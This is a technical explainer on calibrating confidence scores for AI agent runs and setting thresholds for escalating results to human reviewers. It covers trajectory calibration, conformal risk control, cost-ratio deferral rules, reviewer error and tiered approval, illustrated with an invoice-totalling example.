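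Published methods sometimes fill gaps with zeros. When token probabilities are unavailable, TRACER sets that signal to zero and uses the others. A zero can never be the largest signal, so runs without token probabilities will tend to score lower than otherwise identical runs that have them. The two groups shouldn't share a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set undefined statistics to zero, such as the change in confidence between steps in a run with only one step. Perfectly steady confidence also produces a zero. Their model is trained on past runs and uses the number of steps as an input, so it can partly correct for this.

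A safer approach is to record the measurement as missing and use the failure rate of past steps where the same measurement was missing. If a fifth of them failed, the third step gets a risk of 0.20 and the combined risk is 0.28. If the company has no such history, it can escalate the run or assign a deliberately high value. In the invoice case, the company should never record completeness as 100% when a timeout prevented the check.

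### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Multiplying the confidences of each step can give the wrong probability of success for the whole run, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a run of two steps that must both succeed and that depend on the same toss of a fair coin. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the run never succeeds.

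For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both probabilities are 0.5, this equals 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The step scores alone don't determine ρ.

Steps in real runs seem to be related. Lin and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if all earlier steps had. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore made runs look less reliable than they were, except over the first few steps. The evidence from chains of questions was much weaker, as one of four conditions showed a small positive correlation.

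Positive correlation between steps makes the product of accurate success rates too pessimistic. If a company multiplies its agent's step confidences and the result is far too optimistic, positive correlation can't be the cause, and the company should check whether the confidences are too high.

Multiplication does work if each probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. But estimating these probabilities requires many labelled runs, and few may reach the later steps without an error. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, 100 runs provide only about 23 examples for step 15, because the others contain an earlier error.

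Retries cause another problem. If supplier 7's query times out and a second attempt works, one step has failed but the run is fine. A step could instead count as successful whenever the run can still succeed after it. The product rule then holds by definition, but nobody can observe during the run whether a step meets that condition. Lin and colleagues suggest that, with enough labelled runs, fitting a score directly to the outcomes of whole runs may be better.

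### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

Zhang and colleagues score whole runs with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It turns the token probabilities from a finished run into 48 numbers. Of these, 19 describe how confidence changes (mostly from step to step), 14 the first and last steps, 10 how stable confidence is, and 5 the length of the run and its steps. A logistic model multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. One version of the model sets many of the weights to zero, which helps when there are few examples.

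They trained and tested the method on eight sets of questions, most with 500 runs. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted probability and actual success rate after grouping runs by predicted probability. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The table compares three of the question sets: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions). "Rescaled" means the researchers adjusted the last step's confidence with a single fitted number.

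| Question set | ECE, last step | ECE, last step rescaled | ECE, whole run | AUROC, last step | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.686 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.604 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, rescaling the last step's confidence achieves almost the same calibration as the full method, but the full method ranks runs better. The HLE result may be the least useful, even though the calibration error almost disappears. The AUROC rises by only 0.04, and agents fail most questions this hard, so a model that gave nearly every run a low chance of success would also be well calibrated.

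The method can still correct individual cases of overconfidence. In one example that the researchers selected, an agent had to identify an item in a video and find its maximum length on an aquarium's website. It answered 1.3 metres instead of 1.8. The last step's confidence was 0.927, but the whole-run score was 0.276.

A model trained on one kind of task does not always work on another. A model trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA, a similar set of questions, than one trained on HotpotQA itself. But on GPQA its calibration error was 0.304, compared with 0.102 for a model trained on GPQA. A model trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had a calibration error of 0.504 on HLE, compared with 0.031 for one trained on HLE. The two had the same AUROC, so they ranked answers equally well despite the difference in calibration. A company that uses a model trained on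 other tasks may therefore get a usable order of review but still have to refit the probabilities on its own runs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven question sets and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve planning and tools. Its calibration error was better than that of a model trained on GAIA (0.118 versus 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 versus 0.686).

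Simple features work fairly well. When the researchers pooled 3,446 runs from seven question sets, all 48 features together gave an AUROC of 0.843, and the five length features alone gave 0.783. Pooling probably inflates both figures, because run length can help distinguish easy question sets from hard ones. None of the 48 features uses the content of a tool's response, so supplier 9's missing invoices could affect the score only if they changed how confidently the agent wrote.

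### Relational uncertainty propagation

An early error matters more if later steps depend on it. Ma and colleagues try to capture this with a method called RUPA, which represents a run as a graph. Each instruction, action and tool response is a node, and links connect the current step to earlier ones it may depend on. Seven kinds of link mark whether a step directly follows an earlier one, responds to the latest input, repeats earlier work, extends it, offers an alternative to it, reacts to an error, or relates to the original goal.

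The method first assigns each node its own uncertainty. It uses token probabilities for the agent's steps, and errors, empty results and conflicting feedback for tool responses. Each step's risk then also includes a weighted average of the risk at linked earlier steps and a general average of past risk that fades over time.

The weight of a link depends on its type and falls by a fifth with each further step back. Repetition has a strength of 0.95, a reaction to an error 0.85 and simple succession 0.35. A repeated action from three steps ago has a weight of 0.61, which is more than the 0.35 for simple succession from the step immediately before. These figures leave out a further coefficient that the method derives from past runs. Steps also pass on the risk they have received, so supplier 7's timeout at step 8 can still raise the risk of the total at step 14.

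Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with other methods, including their own run of TRACER, on customer service, command-line and general assistant tasks. The table shows each method's average AUROC across the three types of task.

| Model | Token probabilities | TRACER | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.780 |
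| Gemma4-31B | 0.818 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.464 | 0.525 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the highest average for every model and the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task set. But the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method. Plain token probabilities on Gemma4-31B ranked runs better than RUPA did on any of the other five models. On command-line tasks with GPT-oss-120B, RUPA did no better than guessing.

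The links themselves seem to help. On MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones reduced the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about the same as removing the graph. The score could also improve the agent's work. When Qwen3.5-27B generated several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest risk, it completed 21.3% of the command-line tasks, compared with 10.5% when it chose at random.

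## First view: set the threshold from past runs

A whole-run score ranks runs by risk, but a company still has to decide how low a score must be for it to accept the run. Under the first view, it sets this threshold using past runs whose outcomes it has checked. The usual method is conformal risk control, a statistical procedure that limits how often the company accepts a failed run. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, but if it ranks runs badly, more of them go to a human.

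### Counting accepted failures

The company collects n past runs and audits each one to find out whether it failed. It also chooses a limit, α, on the share of all runs that it accepts and that turn out wrong. For each possible threshold, it counts the failed runs that it would have accepted. It then takes the most permissive threshold at which

(1 + accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the company has audited 199 invoice runs, sets α at 5% and considers four thresholds.

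| Threshold | Runs accepted | Accepted failures | (1 + accepted failures) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 110 | 3 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 6 | 3.5% |
| 0.4 | 160 | 9 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 175 | 14 | 7.5% |

With 199 runs, the rule allows 9 accepted failures, so the company chooses a threshold of 0.4. At that threshold, it would have accepted 160 of the runs (80%) and sent the other 39 to a clerk.

Fewer audits make the rule stricter. With 19 runs, the extra 1 in the formula uses up the 5%, so the threshold can't let any failures through. With 18 runs or fewer, the left side is above 5% even with no accepted failures, and the company has to escalate everything. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 audited runs.

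Failures don't all have to count equally. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Risk Control* that the method works for any loss with a fixed maximum, as long as being more cautious never increases the loss. The company could therefore weight each failure by the share of the money that is missing. An accepted total that lacks 20% would count as 0.2 of a failure, and α would limit the average missing share. This suits incomplete results well, but the auditors would have to find out how much was missing from each past run, including unreported gaps like supplier 9's.

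### Why the rule works

Suppose the company could see the outcomes of the 199 runs it has audited and of the next run, 200 in total. It picks the most permissive threshold that accepts at most 10 failures among the 200. If the next run is equally likely to be any of the 200, the chance that it is one of those accepted failures is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

In reality, the company doesn't know how the next run will turn out, so it assumes the worst case, in which the run fails and the threshold lets it through. The extra 1 in the formula is this assumed failure. The assumption can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never accepts more failures, so the 5% limit still holds.

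The argument assumes that runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the next run could just as well have been one of the audited ones. This assumption fails if the vendor updates the model, if a supplier changes its database, or if the company starts buying from abroad. The steps within a run can still depend on each other in any way, because Opoku and Banahene apply the rule to complete runs.

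The 5% is also an average over both the new case and the audited cases that the company happened to collect, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. One company's 199 runs may include unusually few failures with low scores, which would make its threshold too permissive. If the score has no ties and failures are common enough for the limit to matter, the true rate will exceed 5% for about 46% of possible sets of 199 runs.

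Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread in their experiments. In one, a program marked growths in medical images, and the researchers set a limit of 10% on the average share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above 10%. A company that wants to be confident about its own threshold needs a stronger guarantee and more data.

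### A limit on all runs

Conformal risk control limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong. The share of accepted runs that are wrong can be much higher:

share of accepted runs that are wrong = share of all runs that are accepted and wrong / share of runs accepted.

If the company accepts only 20% of its runs, a 5% limit allows 25% of the accepted ones to be wrong. If it accepts 5%, every accepted run could be wrong.

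A company with 1,000 runs a month can use the first figure to estimate that it will accept at most 50 failures a month on average. A clerk deciding whether to trust one accepted total needs the second figure, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls "selective risk".

Selective risk is harder to limit because the number of accepted runs also varies by chance, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out. Selective risk can also rise or fall when the threshold is loosened. If a looser threshold adds 20 correct runs and no failures, for example, the error rate among accepted runs falls. The proof above doesn't cover such a measure, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their procedure can fail almost completely when greater caution sometimes increases the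 loss. Newer methods, such as the one in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), are designed for the error rate among accepted answers.

### How an overall limit can hide a bad group

A limit on accepted failures across all runs can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose 10% of invoice runs involve payments above $100,000. If all the accepted failures fall in this group, the company could accept wrong results in half of these runs and still meet a 5% limit.

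Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that if a group makes up a share p of the cases, an overall limit of α guarantees only that the group's error rate stays below α/p. They studied the individual fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the text of an e-mail or the account that receives a payment. About 12% of the fields specified where an action goes, so an overall limit of 1% could allow errors in about 8% of those fields.

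The company can solve this by giving each important group its own limit and threshold, but each group then needs enough audited cases. The company needs at least 19 audited large-payment runs for a 5% limit, and it would have to audit about 190 runs at random to find them. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials in each calibration set. The lowest limit they could have guaranteed for this group averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They merged it with two other high-risk groups to reach a 1% limit, but the guarantee then applies only to the merged group.

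Separate limits can also stop a lot of useful work. When the system rejected every call with a flagged field, agents completed 9.9% of tasks under separate limits and 27.4% under a single overall limit. Part of this difference is because the overall limit was looser.

### When the agent fails too often

Sometimes an agent is wrong so often that no threshold can meet the target without escalating much of its work. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calculates how much. If the agent's error rate is μ and the company wants an error rate of at most α among accepted results, it must escalate at least

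(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For an agent that is wrong 24% of the time and a target of 10%, this is 15.6%.

The minimum assumes a perfect score, which would send only errors to the clerk. Among 100 results with 24 errors, 15 escalations would leave 9 errors in 85 results (10.6%), and 16 would leave 8 in 84 (9.5%). A real score also sends some correct results to the clerk, so it has to escalate more. A limit on unescalated errors as a share of all runs is slightly easier to meet, because the minimum is then μ − α, or 14%.

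Kotte tested how often three statistical methods could guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted outputs would stay within a target. The tests used six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names from text, answering questions and filling in structured records. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%, the methods could give this guarantee for 51, 72 and 80 combinations.

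Most of the others failed because the models made too many errors. The average error rate was 3% on the easiest dataset and 80% on the hardest. The models are small or fairly old, so current ones would probably qualify more often, but the formula for the minimum applies to any model. The certificates were reliable. Across five random splits, only 1 of the best method's 409 certificates went to a combination that exceeded its target on the test data.

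The methods also differ in how much data they need. For a 5% target, the simplest of Kotte's methods would need 600 accepted results with no errors. Another, which accounts for how much the results vary, would need 141. Conformal risk control can start with 19 audited runs because it limits only an average over all runs.

### When future runs are different

Exchangeability is often an unrealistic assumption for agents, because their tools, data and users change. Opoku and Banahene try to correct for this by giving more weight to audited runs that resemble the current ones. They measure resemblance by comparing features such as the request, the retrieved evidence and the pattern of tool calls.

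The weighting reduces the amount of usable evidence. The effective sample size measures how much remains, and equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 20 of 199 audited runs resemble the current ones and have equal weight, while the rest have none, the effective sample size is 20. The company should treat its threshold as if it came from 20 runs.

As in the SQuAD test, the target was 8% and the tasks were made harder after the thresholds were set. The table gives the share of all later runs that were accepted and wrong.

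| Test | Final-answer score | Whole-run score | Whole-run score, adjusted for drift | Runs stopped by the adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7% |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 10.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85.2% |
| Working agent | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86.4% |

For the two simulations, the last column also includes runs from before the change. The working agent retrieved passages, sometimes called a counting tool, and checked whether the evidence supported its answer. This test is the most informative of the three because an unadjusted whole-run threshold exceeded the target by a wide margin. Even with a good score, a threshold set from a company's past runs can be unreliable if its new runs no longer resemble them.

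The adjusted method met the target by accepting very few runs. It accepted 13.6% of the working agent's runs, and accepted failures made up 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the runs it accepted were failures. In a separate check on one of the simulations, it stopped 97.7% of runs after the change. The tests were deliberately severe and none used a commercial language model, so they don't show how much work a real company would have to escalate.

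The formal guarantee is also weaker after a change. It includes an allowance for chance of √(ln(m/δ)/(2n)), where m is the number of thresholds considered, δ is the accepted probability of error and n is the effective sample size. For the working agent, n was about 321, so with 20 thresholds and 90% confidence the allowance is 9.1 percentage points, which is more than the 8% target. The guarantee also needs a term for how far the new runs differ from the old ones, which Opoku and Banahene have to estimate. In their separate check, the two terms together had a median of 67.5 percentage points. They treat this as a warning that the old runs no longer provide enough support, and recommend escalating more or auditing new runs in such cases.

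Another approach is to adjust the threshold after each result, making it stricter when errors increase. Kotte found that this worked when the data changed gradually, reducing the share of tests that exceeded the target error rate from 60% to 4%. It didn't help when he set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such tests, both with a fixed threshold and with each of seven adjustment speeds. In all 16, the model was wrong at least 40% of the time and the target was 10%, so the only way to meet it was to accept very little of the model's output.

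In the same 16 tests, a monitor that received the outcome of every case, including those it withheld, never exceeded the target. Kotte also proves that without outcomes for withheld cases, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target when conditions change arbitrarily. While such a system withholds everything, it receives no information about the new conditions, so it has no basis for estimating the risk of its first release.

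Companies that escalate usually know the outcomes of only the escalated runs, because the clerk reviews those and nobody checks the accepted ones. Auditing a random sample of accepted runs would show whether failures have become more common, provided the auditors can recognise a silent failure.

### Dividing the limit among stages

Many companies can accept a result at any of several stages. For example, a cheap model might handle an invoice run first and pass it to a better model if its confidence is low. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the overall limit among such stages.

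Each case can be accepted at only one stage, so the total error is the sum of the stages' accepted errors, each counted as a share of all cases. A company with a 5% limit could allow 3% at the first stage and 2% at the second. It fixes the thresholds, then tests each stage on separate cases using the same formula as before. The system goes into use only if every stage passes.

The main benefit is that the company can see which stage causes a problem. In one test on mathematics questions, the three stages' figures added up to 18.2%, below the overall limit of 25%. The system still failed because the third stage's figure was 3.12%, above its limit of 3.07%.

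The results are weaker evidence that such systems work well. The main comparison used an overall limit of 45%, and on the three question sets the method failed its own checks below limits of 30%, 35% and 40%. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the whole cascade on all three sets. If every stage rejects a case, the system still returns the answer with the highest confidence, and the guarantee does not count errors in these answers. This happened in only 3 of 900 test cases but could matter more with stricter thresholds.

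Dividing the limit also requires more audits. If a company splits a 5% limit equally among five stages, each stage has a limit of 1% and needs at least 99 audited cases, with no accepted errors among them.

### Testing the chosen threshold on new cases

Conformal risk control counts every escalated run as a success, although clerks make mistakes too. If a company accepts failures in 5% of all runs, escalates 60%, and its clerks get a tenth of those wrong, 11% of its final results are wrong.

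Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include the reviewer in the calculation. Their framework, developed at the AI company Scale AI, measures the reliability of the agent and the reviewer together:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted results + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed results.

The company sets a reliability target and uses one set of cases to find the cheapest policy that meets it. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on a separate set of cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. If the policy fails, the company may not adjust the threshold and retest on the same cases.

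The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The policy accepted an audit if the agent's stated confidence was high enough and otherwise sent it to a clinician. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. They set a reliability target of 76% and assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time.

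| System | Accuracy without review | AUROC | Audits sent for review | Reliability | Lower bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
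| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review to qualify. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Based on the table, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted audits were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a company can't judge from accuracy alone how much review an agent will need.

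The amount of review needed to meet a single target is still a rough measure, because agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, which leaves few usable thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold happened to be much stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated only five different values, and it could meet the target only if every answer was reviewed. The same problem could explain some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

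GLM-5.2 shows why the second set of cases matters. Its measured reliability was just above the target, but the lower bound was well below it, so it did not qualify. Even perfect reviewers could not have changed this, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the audits. To reduce such failures, the researchers had required each policy to exceed the target by five percentage points on the first set of cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

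All of these results assume that the reviewing clinicians are right 90% of the time, a figure the researchers did not measure. They did calculate how low it could fall before a policy no longer qualified. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify at 67.7%, while GPT-5.4's would need at least 80.5%. The assumption also means that no policy in the study could be more than 90% reliable.

The framework counts a correct verdict of "indeterminate" as a success and keeps it separate from the decision to escalate. Every wrong verdict counts the same unless the company adds a limit on severe failures, and this test had no such limit. The researchers also gave every review the same cost, so the cheapest policy was the one with the fewest reviews, however much harm a wrong audit could cause.

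## Second view: escalate where a review saves more than it costs

The second view is that a company should escalate a result when the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the cost of a review, so those two amounts determine the threshold. Under a 5% limit on accepted failures, by contrast, a wrong total that someone can correct next week counts the same as a payment the company will never get back.

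### The cost-ratio rule

Let r be the probability that a result is wrong, L the loss if the company accepts a wrong result, and c the cost of a review. Accepting the result costs r × L on average. If the reviewer catches every error, escalating it costs c. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

r > c / L.

Suppose a review takes $5 of a clerk's time and a wrong total costs $100 to correct. The threshold for review is a 5% risk of error. For an irreversible payment, where an error costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.5%. If the invoice run has a risk of 3%, the company should release the total, because the expected loss of $3 is less than the $5 review, but send the payments to a clerk, because their expected loss is $30.

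The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. If rejecting a case costs 0.2 times as much as an error, the system should choose a class only when its probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the score has to be accurate mainly near the threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the rule to agents and proves that 1 − c/L is the only confidence threshold that minimises the expected cost, where c is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of an error.

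When an agent improves, the first view's fixed limit on accepted failures allows a looser threshold, so the company can accept some runs that it would previously have escalated. The cost rule still sends a run with a 7% risk and a $100 loss to the clerk, however good the other runs are. If the scores are calibrated, the cost rule also keeps the error rate among accepted runs at or below 5% in this case, because no accepted run has a risk above 5%.

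### What an error costs

The cost of a review is usually easier to estimate than the cost of an error. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated both for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly rate, and estimated the cost of an error from the customers a business would lose. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so it would be worthwhile only if the model had more than about a 64% chance of being wrong.

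With a ratio that high, review may not be the best option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, points out that rejection should cost less than half as much as an error, since a random guess between two classes is right half the time. If a model's yes-or-no answer is probably wrong, reversing it costs less than such a review. An agent's total has no opposite, so this alternative seldom exists for incomplete results.

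Some errors in a task can also do far more harm than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a classifier that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In the paper's main scenario, a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. If the model predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, so the threshold for review is a 1% chance of error. If it predicts a warm day, the only possible error is a false alarm, and the threshold is 33%. These costs are illustrative, but they show why the threshold should depend on what the agent concluded.

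For an incomplete result, the loss also depends on how much is missing, so L should account for the share of the value that is missing. A total that leaves out a larger share of the money should have a lower threshold for escalation.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The basic rule assumes that a review always ends in the right answer. Two simple ways to relax this assumption give very different thresholds.

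In the first case, the clerk overlooks 10% of the errors but never makes a correct result wrong. Escalation then costs c + 0.1 × r × L and is cheaper when r > (c/L) / 0.9. In the second case, the clerk gets 10% of all cases wrong, whether the agent was right or not. Escalation then costs c + 0.1 × L and is cheaper when r > c/L + 0.1.

| Reviewer | Threshold for a $100 error | Threshold for a $1,000 error |
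|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5% | 0.5% |
| Misses 10% of errors | 5.6% | 0.56% |
| Wrong in 10% of all cases | 15% | 10.5% |

For the payment, the two versions of "90% accurate" differ by a factor of 19. In the second version, the clerk gets a tenth of all cases wrong, so even a free review raises the risk of error when the agent's own risk is below 10%. Yu and colleagues use this version, as does Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), where the helper is a stronger model instead of a human. The second version suits a reviewer who redoes the whole task, while the first better suits a clerk who compares the agent's figures with the suppliers' records and changes only what doesn't match.

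A real clerk may do some of both. If the clerk misses a share m of the errors and spoils a share s of the correct results, escalation is cheaper when

r > (c/L + s) / (1 − m + s).

With m at 10% and s at 1%, the threshold for a $100 error is 6.6%. The company therefore has to measure both error rates, and it should measure m separately for unreported gaps. If the clerk misses 95% of gaps like supplier 9's, the threshold for a $100 error rises to 100%, so reviewing for such gaps is never worth $5. Chatrath and colleagues also point out that escalated cases are not a random sample. They may be harder than average, so a reviewer's overall accuracy can overstate how well the reviewer does on them.

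Yu and colleagues prove that review improves accuracy exactly when the reviewer is right more often than the model on the same escalated cases. Their model was right on 93.05% of the days that their system escalated, so that is the reviewer's break-even accuracy. In their test with a simulated reviewer, overall accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. Linear interpolation between the last two results puts the break-even accuracy at about 93%, as predicted.

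However, review can reduce cost even when it reduces accuracy. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the reviewer still caught some of the expensive misses. The cost was 1.994 per day if the rule assumed a perfect reviewer and 1.563 if it used the true 70%, compared with roughly 2.6 for the model's unreviewed predictions.

But a third option, lowering the probability at which the model predicted a warm day, had a still lower cost of 0.596 without any human review. The researchers' system with a perfect reviewer had a cost of 0.567 and sent 44% of days for review. A company should therefore compare review with the lowest-cost automatic response, which may be a retry or a release with the gap stated.

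How accurate reviewers must be also depends on the task. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a related method on 15 datasets, including card fraud and truck failures. Under their standard settings, escalation saved money only while reviewers were wrong in less than 18% of cases. They also calculated that the highest review cost at which escalation still saved money rose from 0.82 to 4.35 when the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50, with a false alarm costing 1. This limit rose only about fivefold while the cost of a miss rose tenfold, probably because the automatic system they used for comparison also becomes more cautious when misses are expensive.

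### The rule needs real probabilities

The cost rule compares r with a fixed number, so unlike conformal risk control, it needs a score that is calibrated, at least near the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are only estimates, and an agent's scores are always estimates.

Yu and colleagues found that ranking errors better doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of decisions. They trained a risk model on six kinds of signal, and it ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869). But decisions based on the risk model cost 0.567 per day, while Chow's rule with the classifier's confidence cost 0.416. The risk model had to estimate risks near 1% from 1,195 days of data with about 100 errors, and it escalated 44% of days instead of 31%. It cost less than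 Chow's rule on six of 12 other classifiers.

Low thresholds are hard to use with any score. To be 95% confident that a group of runs has a risk below 0.5%, a company needs about 600 such runs without a failure. Few companies will have that many audited payment runs of the same kind, so a threshold of 0.5% often means that every payment goes to a clerk.

A score that is too optimistic can also prevent its own correction. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns the accuracy of each confidence level from its reviewers' verdicts. If early results make one level look too good, the system accepts every answer at that level and receives no more verdicts that could correct the estimate. The paper's method instead assumes the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. This leads to more reviews at first, which provide the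 missing evidence.

They tested the method on questions from mathematics and medical exams, using small Qwen models and assuming that the experts were always right. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy, and a simple rule that took the score at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method. On the mathematics questions, where the score was informative, the simple rule was competitive.

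### Sorting actions into tiers

Many companies can't estimate r or L for each result, so they sort actions into tiers by their consequences. Amazon Web Services recommends three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone. It also carries out medium-risk actions, but an operator is told about them. A human must approve high-risk or irreversible actions first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides actions in a similar way, but also includes new kinds of action and low-confidence actions among those that need a human.

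Tiers are a rough form of the cost rule. Suppose a company knows only that its agent's risk is always between 1% and 10%, and a review costs $5. A review is never worthwhile if an error would cost less than $50, because the threshold is then above 10%, and always worthwhile if an error would cost more than $500, because the threshold is then below 1%. A score for the individual run would change the decision only between these amounts. An irreversible payment usually belongs in the top tier, so the company can escalate it without a good score.

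The tiers can go wrong when the type of action is a poor guide to the loss. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests letting read-only operations run without approval and requiring stricter approval for financial transactions. In the invoice run, both gaps arise in read-only steps. The clerk sees the run only at step 15 and could notice the gaps only if shown the earlier steps. If the agent only had to report the total, no step would require approval, even if the company then used the figure to decide on a loan. A company should therefore also consider how people will use the result.

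The same guidance advises against using a language model to set the tier if it has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because a malicious document could cause it to classify a harmful action as harmless. Fixed rules should make the final decision. In this respect, they have an advantage over a risk score from the agent or an LLM judge.

### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule can call for more reviews than the clerks have time for. The company then has to choose the reviews that save the most. With a perfect reviewer, the expected saving from reviewing a result is r × L − c.

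| Run | Risk | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Saving from a $5 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $40 | $12 | $7 |
| B | 10% | $300 | $30 | $25 |
| C | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | $35 |
| D | 4% | $100 | $4 | −$1 |

A clerk with time for one review should take run C, even though it has the lowest risk of the four. Ranking by risk alone would put run A first. Run D should go out unreviewed even if the clerk has nothing else to do, provided that the time is really worth $5. Yu and colleagues prove that reviewing the runs with the largest savings first, and stopping when the savings reach zero, gives the lowest expected cost for any number of reviews. If some reviews take longer than others, the company can rank by saving per minute instead, which is usually a good approximation.

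*Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that when the number of reviews is fixed, only the order of the scores matters, so they needn't be calibrated. That is true if every error costs the same. If the company ranks runs by risk times loss (r × L), some distortions in the scores can change the order. Halving every risk leaves it unchanged, but understating only the high risks can move run A below run D.

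#### Whether a review can fix the problem

A review may also find an error that the reviewer can't correct. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, include this in their ranking:

review value = risk × fixability × harm / review cost.

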